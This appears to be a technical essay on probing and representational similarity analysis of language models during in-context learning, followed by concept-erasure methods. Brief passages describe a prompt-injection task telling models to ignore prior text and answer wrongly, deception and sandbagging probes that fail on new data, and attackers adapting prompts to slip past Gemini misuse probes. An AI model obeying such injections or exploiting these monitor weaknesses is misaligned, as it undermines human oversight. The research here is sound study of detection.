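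Take four invented prompts about the lines $y = 20x+5$, $y = 20x+9$, $y = 3x+5$ and $y = 3x+9$, in that order. Let $M_0$ be the similarities when each prompt has only two points, and $M_6$ the similarities after the researcher adds six more:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad
M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&.62&.58&.64\\.62&1&.60&.56\\.58&.60&1&.60\\.64&.56&.60&1\end{pmatrix}\quad
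M_6=\begin{pmatrix}1&.80&.50&.46\\.80&1&.52&.44\\.50&.52&1&.76\\.46&.44&.76&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With two points, prompts with the same slope are barely more alike than prompts with different slopes. The correlation over the six different pairs is 0.27 with two points and 0.98 with eight.

These correlations leave out the diagonal, where each prompt is compared with itself and both matrices contain a 1. Including it would raise the alignment of $M_0$ from 0.27 to 0.60. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* includes a simulation in which this mistake produces convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. Yousefi and colleagues do not say how they treated the diagonal. With 256 prompts, it makes up 256 of 65,536 entries, so including it would change their results much less than in this example.

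### Points on a line

Each prompt in the first task lists points on a straight line and ends with an $x$ coordinate, for which the model has to supply the $y$. The paper's sample prompt lists (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), which lie on $y = 20x + 5$. It ends with an $x$ of 0.49, so the correct answer is 14.8. The researchers measured a model's error as the absolute difference between its answer and the correct one.

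The researchers wrote 256 prompts about 16 lines with 8 different slopes, and varied the number of points per prompt from two to eight. Two points determine a line, so they counted a two-point prompt as having no additional examples and an eight-point prompt as having six.

The probe was a logistic regression that predicted which of the eight slopes a prompt's line had. The researchers randomly split the prompts into training and test sets, measured accuracy on the test set, and did this ten times with a new split each time.

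Both models made smaller errors when given more points. Hypothesis alignment and probe accuracy also rose in both models at every tested layer except the first. The researchers tested five layers per model: the first, the middle, the last and the two halfway between those. Mean pooling generally gave lower alignment, but alignment still rose with the number of points. Across numbers of points, higher probe accuracy went with smaller model errors.

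*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a task where a model infers concepts. One measure of alignment compares the model's similarity structure with its own structure after 120 demonstrations. This alignment rose from 0.759 with one demonstration to 0.962 with 24, and its correlation with the model's accuracy was 0.976. Because the model is compared with itself, some convergence is expected as the number of demonstrations grows. The slope matrix of Yousefi and colleagues is a stricter standard in this respect because it comes from the task rather than the model.

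### Prompts about the same line

With 256 prompts and only 16 lines, a random split almost certainly puts prompts about the same line in both the training and the test set. Yousefi and colleagues describe no step that prevents this, so their probe could have learned to identify each line, for instance from its typical $y$ values, and output the slope it was trained on for that line. Repeating the split ten times does not help, because the same lines will almost certainly appear in both sets each time. Such a probe might well also improve with the number of points, since a line is easier to identify from eight points than from two.

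A stricter test would train the probe on one line of each slope and test it on the other. The data have two lines per slope, so this is possible, but a probe trained on only one line per slope would have little chance of learning to distinguish slopes.

Prompts about the same line also affect RSA. Suppose there are two lines per slope and 16 prompts per line, so each prompt shares its slope with 31 others, 15 of which are about the same line. Suppose also that a model's hidden states group prompts only by line, so that $M_{ij}$ is 1 for two prompts about the same line and 0 for all other pairs. The correlation with $H$ would be 0.67, even though the hidden states would be no more similar for two different lines with equal slopes than for any other two lines. The researchers could have checked for this by leaving out pairs about the same line.

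Yousefi and colleagues could also have tested competing hypotheses. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) say that explaining some of the variation in a set of similarities is "a very low bar" for a hypothesis, because many different hypotheses will do so. They recommend comparing several and testing which one fits significantly better. In the regression task, Yousefi and colleagues used only the slope matrix. Matrices for "same line" and "similar $y$ values" would have shown whether slope explains anything beyond these simpler properties.

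### More points and the flat first layer

Additional points may also make the slope easier to estimate from the numbers alone, regardless of how the language model processes them. Two exact points are enough to calculate the slope, but a simple probe does not solve equations, and rougher methods benefit from more data.

For example, the range of the $y$ values in a prompt (the largest minus the smallest) equals the steepness of the line times the range of the $x$ values. Suppose the $x$ values are random numbers between 0 and 1, where those in the sample prompt lie. With two points, the range of the $x$ values averages 1/3, with a standard deviation of 71% of that average. With eight points, it averages 7/9, and the standard deviation is only 17% of the average. Someone who looked only at the range of the $y$ values could therefore estimate the steepness much better from eight points than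 from two, without knowing which $y$ belongs to which $x$.

The flat result at the first layer partly answers this concern, because a probe there might also have improved if extra numbers in the text were enough to make the slope readable. Llama models split numbers into single digits, so a vector pooled at the first layer mostly contains information about which digits occur. Even the range of the $y$ values is hard to get from that, because the model first has to assemble the digits into numbers. The flat result therefore rules out only an explanation based on the digits alone. Later layers could still assemble the numbers, as they would for any text that contains numbers, and the probe could then estimate the slope from their range. If "first layer" means the first entry in the software's list, which holds the token embeddings, the comparison is weaker still, because at that stage the tokens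 have not exchanged any information.

A better baseline would be a probe trained directly on the coordinates, to see whether it improves as much from two points to eight as the middle-layer probe did.

Another option is to reorder the points, which changes the model's behaviour but not the set of coordinates. In an appendix to an early version of the paper, Yousefi and colleagues tried up to five orders for the same points. The order affected Llama-2's errors, though less when there were more points, and an order that worked well for Vicuna did not necessarily do so for Llama-2. If the slope were also easier to decode in the orders that led to smaller errors, the number of points could not explain the difference.

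### Names, activities and distractors

The second task tests reading comprehension. In one prompt, Patricia is reading a book, Joseph is swimming, and Oliver is doing the same thing as Patricia. Oliver is also Joseph's neighbour, an irrelevant detail that may lead the model to answer "swimming". The model has to say what Oliver is doing.

The researchers built these prompts from 100 simple sentences that combined 10 names with 10 activities. They chose different distractors for the two models because the models had trouble with different ones. The solved example came from a separate set of 100 sentences with different names and activities, so the model could not copy the answer from it. One example significantly improved the accuracy of both models.

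This time the researchers set up three hypothesis matrices. In $H_{act}$, two prompts have a similarity of 1 if their correct answers contain the same activity. In $H_{name}$, they have a similarity of 1 if their questions are about the same person. $H_{comb}$ combines the two, with 1 for a match on both, 0.5 for a match on one and 0 for no match. The task is useful because $H_{act}$ is about the answer, which the model has to work out by connecting two sentences.

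The results were less uniform than those for the lines. After one example, Vicuna's alignment rose significantly for all three matrices, while Llama-2's rose significantly for activity and for the combination but not for name. The researchers then tested the combined matrix at five layers of each model. In Vicuna, alignment rose significantly in the middle and deeper layers. In Llama-2, the predicted increase was significant only at layer 60, even though the model answered more accurately after the example.

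The significance test was probably also too lenient. Yousefi and colleagues compared the correlations before and after the example using Fisher's z-transformation and a threshold of $p < 0.01$. That test assumes independent observations, but each prompt appears in many pairs, so one unusual prompt affects many entries of the matrix. Nili and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the labels of whole stimuli or resampling the stimuli. If the Fisher test counted every pair as a separate observation, its p-values were too small. That casts some doubt on the significant results, but it makes the lack of an effect in four of Llama-2's five layers more striking.

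For Vicuna, adding an example may also have changed the prompt format. In the paper's sample prompts for Vicuna, only the one with an example has "Question:" and "Answer:" labels. If those samples are typical, part of the change in the hidden states could come from the new format.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the correct activity from prompts with one, two or three of the simple sentences. Both the probe and the model's answers became less accurate as the number of sentences grew. Decodability and behaviour again change together, here because the task gets harder rather than because the prompt gains an example.

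### Attention to the informative sentence

For the same prompts, Yousefi and colleagues introduced *attention ratio analysis*. It measures how much of the attention from the model's answer goes to the sentence that contains the solution, such as "Patricia is reading a book". They let the model answer, fed the prompt and the answer back into it together, and recorded the attention weights. If $r$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $s$ the informative sentence, $p$ the whole prompt, and $A_{ij}$ the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the ratio is

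$$A(r,s,p) = \frac{\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i\in r}\sum_{j\in s} A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{i\in r}\sum_{k\in p} A_{ik}}.$$

A value of 1 means that a token in the informative sentence receives as much attention as the average token of the prompt. In the main analysis, $A_{ij}$ is the maximum over all attention heads of a layer.

After one example, the ratio rose significantly, most strongly in the middle layers, and it was higher when the answer was correct. The researchers describe this rise as consistent across five layers of both models, but a figure caption lists the last layer of Llama-2 as an exception. When they averaged over the heads instead of taking the maximum, the ratio rose in every tested layer of both models except the last.

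The formula itself may account for part of the rise, because its denominator averages attention over the whole prompt, including any added example. Suppose that a question has 40 tokens with an average attention of 0.02, and that tokens in the informative sentence receive 0.03. The ratio is 1.5. If a 40-token example is added and each of its tokens receives a quarter of the question's average, the average over the prompt falls to 0.0125 on the same scale and the ratio rises to 2.4, even though the informative sentence receives no more attention relative to the rest of the question. (If the example's tokens received more attention on average than the question's, the ratio would fall instead.) Dividing by the attention to the question alone, or to the distracting sentence, would avoid the problem.

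The link between the ratio and correct answers is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured attention from the words of the finished answer. An answer that contains "reading a book" may well attend to the same words in the prompt, and an answer that contains "swimming" may attend to the sentence about Joseph. A high ratio could therefore be partly a result of a correct answer. Measuring attention at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, would remove this ambiguity.

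### An earlier task on prompt injection

The paper first appeared in September 2023 under another title, *In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, with a third task that the final version of February 2024 omits. In that task, the prompts gave the model the role of Hannah, who always answers factually. Some prompts also contained an injected instruction to ignore everything before it and answer incorrectly. These injections made both models less accurate, and one correctly solved example at the start of the prompt made the models more robust.

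The changes in alignment at the last layer do not fit the improvement very well. The correct answer to each question was an activity, but under the deceptive instruction, an example raised Llama-2's alignment with the name matrix from 0.066 to 0.342 and lowered its alignment with the activity matrix from 0.055 to 0.017. In Vicuna, alignment rose from 0.061 to 0.176 for names and stayed at about 0.040 for activities. Yousefi and colleagues suggested that the greater similarity of prompts about the same person might explain the robustness. But if they had predicted in advance that the hidden states would come to reflect the answer, these results would have counted against that prediction.

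The researchers also measured how far each prompt's hidden state moved when they added the example. This distance correlated with the change in behaviour at 0.488 in Llama-2 and 0.422 in Vicuna. The measure does not depend on a choice of hypothesis matrix, but it does not show what changed in the hidden state.

### What "mediate" would require

In the abstract, Yousefi and colleagues say they study how changes in hidden states and attention "mediate improvement in behavior", and they expect their methods to clarify how "latent representations shape LLM behavior". In the introduction, they write that better encoding of the relevant information "in turn improves behavior". They are more cautious in the discussion, where they write "we do not isolate causal circuits", but in the same sentence they claim to demonstrate "the behavioral effect of improved task representations".

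Their experiments cannot support that last claim. Mediation would mean that the examples change the hidden states and that this change improves the answers. The researchers varied only the prompt, which could have affected the hidden states and the answers separately, and never altered a hidden state while keeping the prompt the same.

For the lines, such a test could start with a two-point prompt on which the model makes a large error. The researcher would replace the slope information in the model's hidden states at a middle layer with the slope information from an eight-point prompt about the same line, then run the remaining layers as usual. A smaller error would be evidence that the model uses the slope information at that layer. If the error stayed the same, the probe might have found information that the model does not need there.

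## What a correlation between hidden states and behaviour can show

In the 2023 study by Yousefi and colleagues, the slope of a line became easier to decode from the hidden states as the models' errors shrank. At least three causal arrangements can produce such a correlation, and its strength does not help to tell them apart.

### One correlation, three explanations

Later layers may use the slope information at a middle layer to calculate the missing $y$.

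Alternatively, the added points may improve the slope information and the answer separately. Suppose the model interpolates between the listed points nearest to the new $x$, without using the slope. Adding points would then reduce its errors because the nearest points would be closer to $x$. It would also make the slope easier to decode.

The hidden state may also reflect an answer the model has already worked out. If an early layer has estimated $y$ by interpolation, a probe at a later layer can decode the slope partly from this estimate, and will do so more accurately when the estimate is good.

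The following invented figures give a probe's accuracy and a model's mean error for prompts with two to eight points.

| Additional examples | Probe accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 2.3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.997, but it would be the same under all three explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. Such a strong correlation is also unsurprising, because any two quantities that change steadily with the number of examples will correlate strongly over four rows. The number of examples, which is roughly proportional to the length of the prompt, itself has a correlation of −0.97 with the error.

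The researcher could test the first explanation by transplanting slope information from eight-point prompts into two-point prompts. If the model uses the slope information to compute its answer, the error should fall from 6 towards 2.3. Under either of the other explanations, it should stay near 6. To distinguish those two, the researcher could alter the model's early estimate of $y$ and see whether the probe's output changes with it.

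Even without an intervention, the order of the layers gives a little evidence about whether the probe is reading the slope off a finished answer. The hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 20 cannot reflect an answer that the model only works out at layer 30. If the slope becomes decodable several layers before the answer does, this explanation is less likely, although a weak probe might have missed the answer in the earlier layers. The layer order doesn't show whether the examples improve the slope information and the answer separately.

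### Comparing prompts with the same number of examples

A researcher can control for the most obvious common cause, the number of examples, by comparing only prompts that have the same number. On prompts with two additional examples, the mean error is 4. If only the number of examples linked the probe's accuracy to the error, the error would average 4 whether or not the probe identified the slope. If the error instead averages 2.2 on the 55% of prompts where the probe is right and 6.2 on the other 45%, something else connects the probe's accuracy to the error.

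The common cause could still be a property of the prompts. When the points lie close together, small inaccuracies matter more, both for a probe that estimates the slope and for a model that extrapolates to a distant $x$. Steep lines also produce larger absolute errors than shallow ones, and some slopes may be harder for a probe to identify. The researcher can compare prompts with the same slope and similar spacing, but these will still differ in other ways, any of which might affect both the hidden state and the answer. The comparison is also consistent with the hidden state reflecting a finished answer, because the slope would be easier to read on prompts where the model has a good estimate of $y$.

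### What mediation analysis assumes

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In its simplest form it fits two equations, here with $n$ for the number of additional examples, $a$ for the probe's accuracy and $e$ for the error:

$$a = a_0 + \alpha n, \qquad e = e_0 + \tau n + \beta a.$$

The product $\alpha\beta$ is the indirect effect, the part of each example's effect that supposedly passes through the hidden state, and $\tau$ is the direct effect. For the invented table, least squares gives $\alpha = 0.053$, $\beta = -16.5$ and $\tau = 0.27$. On this reading, each additional example lowers the error by 0.87 through the hidden state and raises it by 0.27 in other ways, so the hidden state would account for 144% of the net improvement.

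The calculation uses only the table, so it would give the same result even if the hidden state had no effect on the answer. The error falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line in $n$ doesn't fit it. Probe accuracy happens to level off in a similar way, so the regression attributes the curvature in the error to probe accuracy.

With thousands of prompts and a more flexible model, a researcher could avoid this artefact. But the analysis would still assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the slope information and the error, and that the examples don't change some third thing that affects both. For instance, the examples might lead the language model to treat the prompt as arithmetic rather than as a list of coordinates, which could make the slope information clearer and the interpolation more accurate. Assigning the number of examples at random doesn't guarantee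 that either assumption holds, because it makes prompts with different numbers of examples comparable, and the analysis also compares prompts with different hidden states.

Measurement error can bias the result in the other direction. If the whole effect went through the slope information but the probe measured that information poorly, part of the effect would appear to be direct.

Psychologists and epidemiologists often have to accept such assumptions because they cannot set the intermediate variable, whereas a researcher can set it in a language model whose weights are public.

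### Labels made from a model's own hidden states

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) varied other factors as well as the number of examples. They studied eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and built the classification tasks from the models' own hidden states.

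The researchers first ran a model on each sentence of a data set about everyday morality and averaged its hidden states at one layer into a vector $h_i$. They then chose an axis $w$, a direction in the space of these vectors, and labelled the sentence 1 if $w^{\top}h_i > 0$ and 0 otherwise. In the prompt, they told the model that it was taking part in a neurofeedback experiment and listed sentences with their labels as "scores". The model had to predict the score of the next sentence. Each sequence had 500 sentences, so they could track accuracy as the examples accumulated.

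Xiong and colleagues took one axis from a logistic regression on the data set's moral labels. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary, numbered from most to least variance. The models learned the labels from the logistic-regression axis and the first few components much faster and more accurately than labels from components 32, 128 and 512.

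For each condition, the researchers also measured how the two classes of sentences were arranged in the final layer. *Capacity* measures how easily a flat boundary separates the classes. *Radius* and *dimension* describe how widely each class spreads and in how many directions. The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the distance between the class centres with the variation within the classes. On the easy axes, capacity and signal-to-noise ratio rose with more examples, while radius and dimension fell. The four measures changed little on the hard axes. The table shows how each measure correlated with accuracy.

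| Measure | Eight models, one data set | One model, five data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Varying the axis is better than varying only the number of examples, because the sentences, the prompt format and the number of examples can stay the same while the labels change. None of these can then explain why one axis is easier than another. The researchers also ran every sequence a second time with all labels swapped, which cancels any preference for answering 0 or 1. Most principal components have little to do with morality, so a model can't do well just by recognising a familiar category.

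The design therefore supports the claim that the choice of axis affects both accuracy and geometry, but not that geometry affects accuracy. Each data point in the correlations combines a model, an axis, the layer the labels came from and a number of examples. The axis and the number of examples influence both accuracy and geometry, so the correlation of −0.87 has the same three possible explanations as the −0.997 in the invented table. A stricter test would hold the axis and the number of examples fixed.

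The final layer poses a further difficulty. At the position where the model predicts the score, it gives 1 a higher probability than 0 exactly when $(u_1-u_0)^{\top}h > 0$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the columns of the output matrix for the two scores. If the model is right 90% of the time, a linear classifier with the direction $u_1-u_0$ is also right 90% of the time, so separability at this position is partly a measure of the model's accuracy.

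Xiong and colleagues averaged the hidden states over many tokens, which weakens this link but raises a different problem. The last layer's hidden state for a token in the middle of a sentence is used only to predict the next token. Attention heads at the score position take their input from lower layers. So unless the average includes the score position, the measured vectors cannot influence the predicted score. At best, they resemble hidden states from lower layers that do influence it.

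The researchers also ran six simple learning rules on the final-layer vectors to see which best reproduced the models' answers, including the wrong ones. The best match was a prototype learner, which averages the vectors seen so far in each class and picks the class with the nearer average. The rules it beat included one that compares the new sentence with every stored example and one that adjusts a linear classifier after each label. But more flexible linear learners got more labels right from the same vectors, so the vectors contained information about the labels that the models' answers did not reflect. The match is only in behaviour, so it doesn't show whether any part of a model computes class averages.

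Accuracy can also improve with quite different changes in geometry. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares models given five solved examples in the prompt with models fine-tuned to about the same accuracy, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With five examples, the hidden states in early layers formed clusters that matched the subjects closely. On an index where 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match, Llama-3 8B reached 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. In the fine-tuned models, early layers mixed the subjects, and late layers grouped the questions by the letter of the answer. Subject clusters are therefore not necessary for this level of accuracy, at least in a fine-tuned model.

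Part of the clustering may come from the prompts. Their examples came from a set with only five questions per subject. If each prompt's examples were about its own subject, as is usual for this benchmark, all five-example prompts about law contained the same five law questions in some order, and we would expect their early hidden states to be similar.

### How similarity measures can mislead

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show how much the result of RSA can depend on the choice of stimuli. They simulate two systems that process animals and vehicles. In one system, the similarity between two objects depends on the distance between them in a space of stimulus features, and in the other it depends on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle vary together,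 so the similarity matrices correlate strongly even though the systems transform their inputs differently. For dogs and airplanes, distance and angle diverge, and the correlation between the same two systems is low.

According to *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), similar inputs tend to have similar representations even in untrained networks with random weights, which can make two such networks look alike. The paper adjusts for the similarity of the inputs before comparing the networks. Researchers who study in-context learning could likewise adjust for how similar the texts of their prompts are.

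RSA can also miss information that a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly non-linear. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, even though the output layer read both in the same way.

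A rough calculation shows how this affects RSA. It assumes that the two features are independent and that each takes two equally common values and lies along a single direction, and it ignores all other variation. Having the same value of the easy feature then changes the similarity of two inputs ten times as much as having the same value of the hard one. The hypothesis alignment would be 0.995 for a matrix based on the easy feature and 0.10 for one based on the hard feature. A researcher might conclude that the network barely represents the hard feature, although its outputs for that feature are always correct.

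Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. In the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues describe, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked much like networks trained only on the easy one and very unlike networks trained only on the hard one. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Non-linear features can also take several forms that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads their variance over more directions.

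This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that models more readily learn labels based on high-variance directions. Variance may well affect what a model can learn from a prompt, even though it is a poor guide to which features the model already computes with.

Two representations can even support exactly the same behaviour and have different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons whose preferred directions on a circle are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferences by an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees still lets a linear readout recover the stimulus direction perfectly, but the similarity between the responses to north and east is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. This similarity is 0 at 0 degrees, where each of the four compass directions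 activates its own neuron, and 0.5 at 45 degrees, where neighbouring directions share a neuron. Likewise, adding examples to a prompt could change hypothesis alignment without changing what later layers can read.

A system can use information that no ordinary probe would find. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result affects the outcome, but none can be read without the key. Nothing suggests that language models use such a scheme.

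### The same debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists debated decoding before it was applied to language models. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They consider it false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier is using. For instance, classifiers applied to brain scans decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, even though most cells in MT encode it and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Ritchie and colleagues also reject the reply that the inference to representation is justified if the decoded activity predicts behaviour.

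Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, apply some of these lessons to machine learning. They mention the problem of "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that wouldn't mean the retina recognises objects. They advise using probes to find candidates for causal experiments.

*Choice probability*, a measure used in neuroscience, corresponds closely to the prompt-by-prompt correlation. It describes how well fluctuations in a neuron's activity predict an animal's decision, with 0.5 as chance. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) lists three explanations for values above 0.5. The activity may influence the decision, the decision may feed back into the activity, or something else, such as an expected reward, may influence both.

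The researchers tested these explanations in four macaques that judged moving dots or visual patterns. They recorded local field potentials, which are electrical signals from many cells at once, in two areas of the visual cortex, then injected a drug that stopped the local neurons from firing. The field potentials persisted because they partly reflect input from elsewhere, but the silenced neurons could no longer influence the decision. At frequencies of 70 to 150 hertz, choice probability, which measures how well the signal predicts the animal's choice, fell from 0.521 to 0.501, or chance. At 30 to 70 hertz, it was 0.526 before the injection and 0.521 after it. The two correlations were almost the same before the injection, but only the higher-frequency one disappeared after it, as expected if that correlation reflected the neurons' influence on the decision.

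An animal's neurons respond a little differently each time it sees the same stimulus, so an experimenter can study these fluctuations while the stimulus stays constant. Researchers who study transformers lack this advantage, because the same prompt produces the same hidden states apart from rounding differences. Any other natural variation in the hidden states comes from differences between prompts, which also influence the answer. To vary the hidden states while keeping the prompt constant, a researcher has to intervene.

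Silencing neurons can also give ambiguous results. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys fire in ways that track the evidence for a decision. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites experiments that cast doubt on these neurons' role in decisions, because silencing them had no effect on judgments of motion. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022) later found that silencing does impair decisions, but that the animals compensate for the deficit. Similarly, if ablating part of a language model has no effect, that part may still contribute to the behaviour, because the rest of the model may compensate for its loss.

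### Predicting behaviour on new data

Predicting behaviour on a new kind of data is a harder test for a probe than matching behaviour within one data set, because the researcher fixes the probe's weights in advance and any accidental regularity of the old data may be missing from the new. Suppose a slope probe relies on the range of the $y$ values, and its training prompts all had $x$ values between 0 and 1. On prompts with $x$ values between 0 and 10, it would estimate a slope of 20 when the true slope was 2.

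A probe that predicts behaviour on new data may still read information that the model does not use, because a common cause may produce both that information and the behaviour in the new data too. This does not matter if the probe is only used as a detector. A probe that reliably identifies deceptive answers is useful even if the model would answer the same way without the information the probe reads.

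*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares how well directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detect a behaviour and how well they steer the model. For deception and high-stakes situations, directions found by logistic regression were best at detecting the behaviour on new kinds of data. But adding the difference between the two classes' averages to the hidden states had the largest effect on the model's yes-or-no judgments of whether the behaviour was present. For sycophancy, the difference between averages was better at detection, and the logistic regression direction had the larger effect on the model's judgments.

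The deception probes also show that results on a familiar test set can be misleading. Three of the five had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out examples like those they were trained on, in which identical text followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The best probe still reached 0.992 on another data set, in which only the context made an answer deceptive. But none did better than 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed.

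Other probes transfer well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct, so that the model can stop early if it won't. A probe trained on the school problems of GSM8K worked almost as well on the competition problems of OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but still better than every baseline.

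The directions a probe can use can greatly affect how well it works on new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted deception probes to a few principal components of the training data. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on three new data sets as probes trained on those sets. To find good components without using the new data, they had a language model judge from example texts whether each component seemed to express deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on a data set about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most seemed to encode superficial features of the training texts.

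*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports that restricting a probe to fewer dimensions made it generalise less well. A non-linear probe for correct answers, trained on trivia questions, scored 0.76 on new questions from the same set and 0.65 on questions about more obscure facts. Compressing the hidden states from 2,304 dimensions to 16 or fewer removed the probe's ability to judge obscure facts but affected its performance on the original type of question much less. An ordinary test on held-out questions from the same set would therefore have missed the loss. The two papers study different models and behaviours, but their results are compatible if keeping the useful dimensions matters more than how many are kept.

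Google DeepMind uses probes with the public versions of Gemini to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Part of the solution was to have each of several scoring heads use only its highest-scoring token instead of averaging over the text. The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either method alone. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts, in effect searching for harmful requests that the probe would score as harmless.

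## Removing what a probe found

A researcher can change a hidden state without changing the prompt by editing the state partway through the computation. After a probing study, the obvious edit is to delete the information the probe found and then run the remaining layers. If later layers use that information, the model's answers should get worse.

### Deleting one direction

Suppose a linear probe distinguishes French from Spanish translation prompts after layer 20 of a 40-layer model. Its weights point in some direction, which the researcher scales to a vector $w$ of length one. The model runs as usual up to layer 20. The researcher then replaces each hidden state $h$ with

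$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

and lets the remaining layers run. The number $h\cdot w$ measures how far $h$ extends along $w$, and the subtraction takes away exactly that part. With $w=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $h=(3,1)$, $h\cdot w$ is 2.6 and $h'$ is $(1.44, -1.08)$. Since $h'\cdot w$ is 0 for every prompt, the original probe can no longer tell the two languages apart. The researcher has to edit all tokens, because later attention heads could otherwise bring the language back from "bonjour" and "merci".

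The formula sets the component along $w$ to zero, which may be an unusual value. If $h\cdot w$ is around 9 for Spanish and 11 for French, both become 0, and the model may fail because of the shift of about 10 rather than the lost difference of 2. Setting the component to its average over all prompts avoids the large shift.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that a new linear classifier can often still recover the property after one deletion, because several directions partly capture it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore repeats the deletion:

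1. Fit a linear probe with weight matrix $W$ to predict the property.
2. Project all hidden states onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx=0$. With two classes, this is the formula above. With more classes, one round removes several directions.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected hidden states, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common class.

Directions from different rounds are at right angles, so the researcher can combine all the deletions into one projection and apply it while the model runs.

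Ravfogel and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to try to remove gender associations from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, so the later layers of a transformer, which are not linear, may still be able to use what remains.

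### Erasure in one step

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection removes gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the other relations between the vectors less. The projection removes the direction between the averages of the two gender classes.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. The "if" direction holds because, for any convex loss, a linear probe's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every hidden state were replaced by its class average. When those averages are equal, the replacement gives the probe the same input for every class, so it can't beat a constant guess.

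To erase a property linearly, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states that any affine map can achieve. For two classes whose averages differ by $\delta$, the general formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta ,$$

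where $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all hidden states. The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two class averages, so the edit moves them together by $\delta$ and closes the gap. Because the formula subtracts $\mu$ first, the overall average stays where it was. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the simple projection used in steering is a special case of LEACE, for hidden states with an average of zero and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction.

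The theorem also shows why deleting a probe's direction $w$ can fail. Deleting it changes the difference between the averages from $\delta$ to $\delta-(\delta\cdot w)w$, which is zero only if $w$ is parallel to $\delta$. The two often aren't parallel, because training also reduces a probe's weights on coordinates with a lot of irrelevant variation, even if the classes differ there.

LEACE also works for numerical properties. A researcher could apply it to the hidden states from the prompts about lines, and then no linear regression could predict the slope from the edited states better than always guessing the average slope.

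### Amnesic probing

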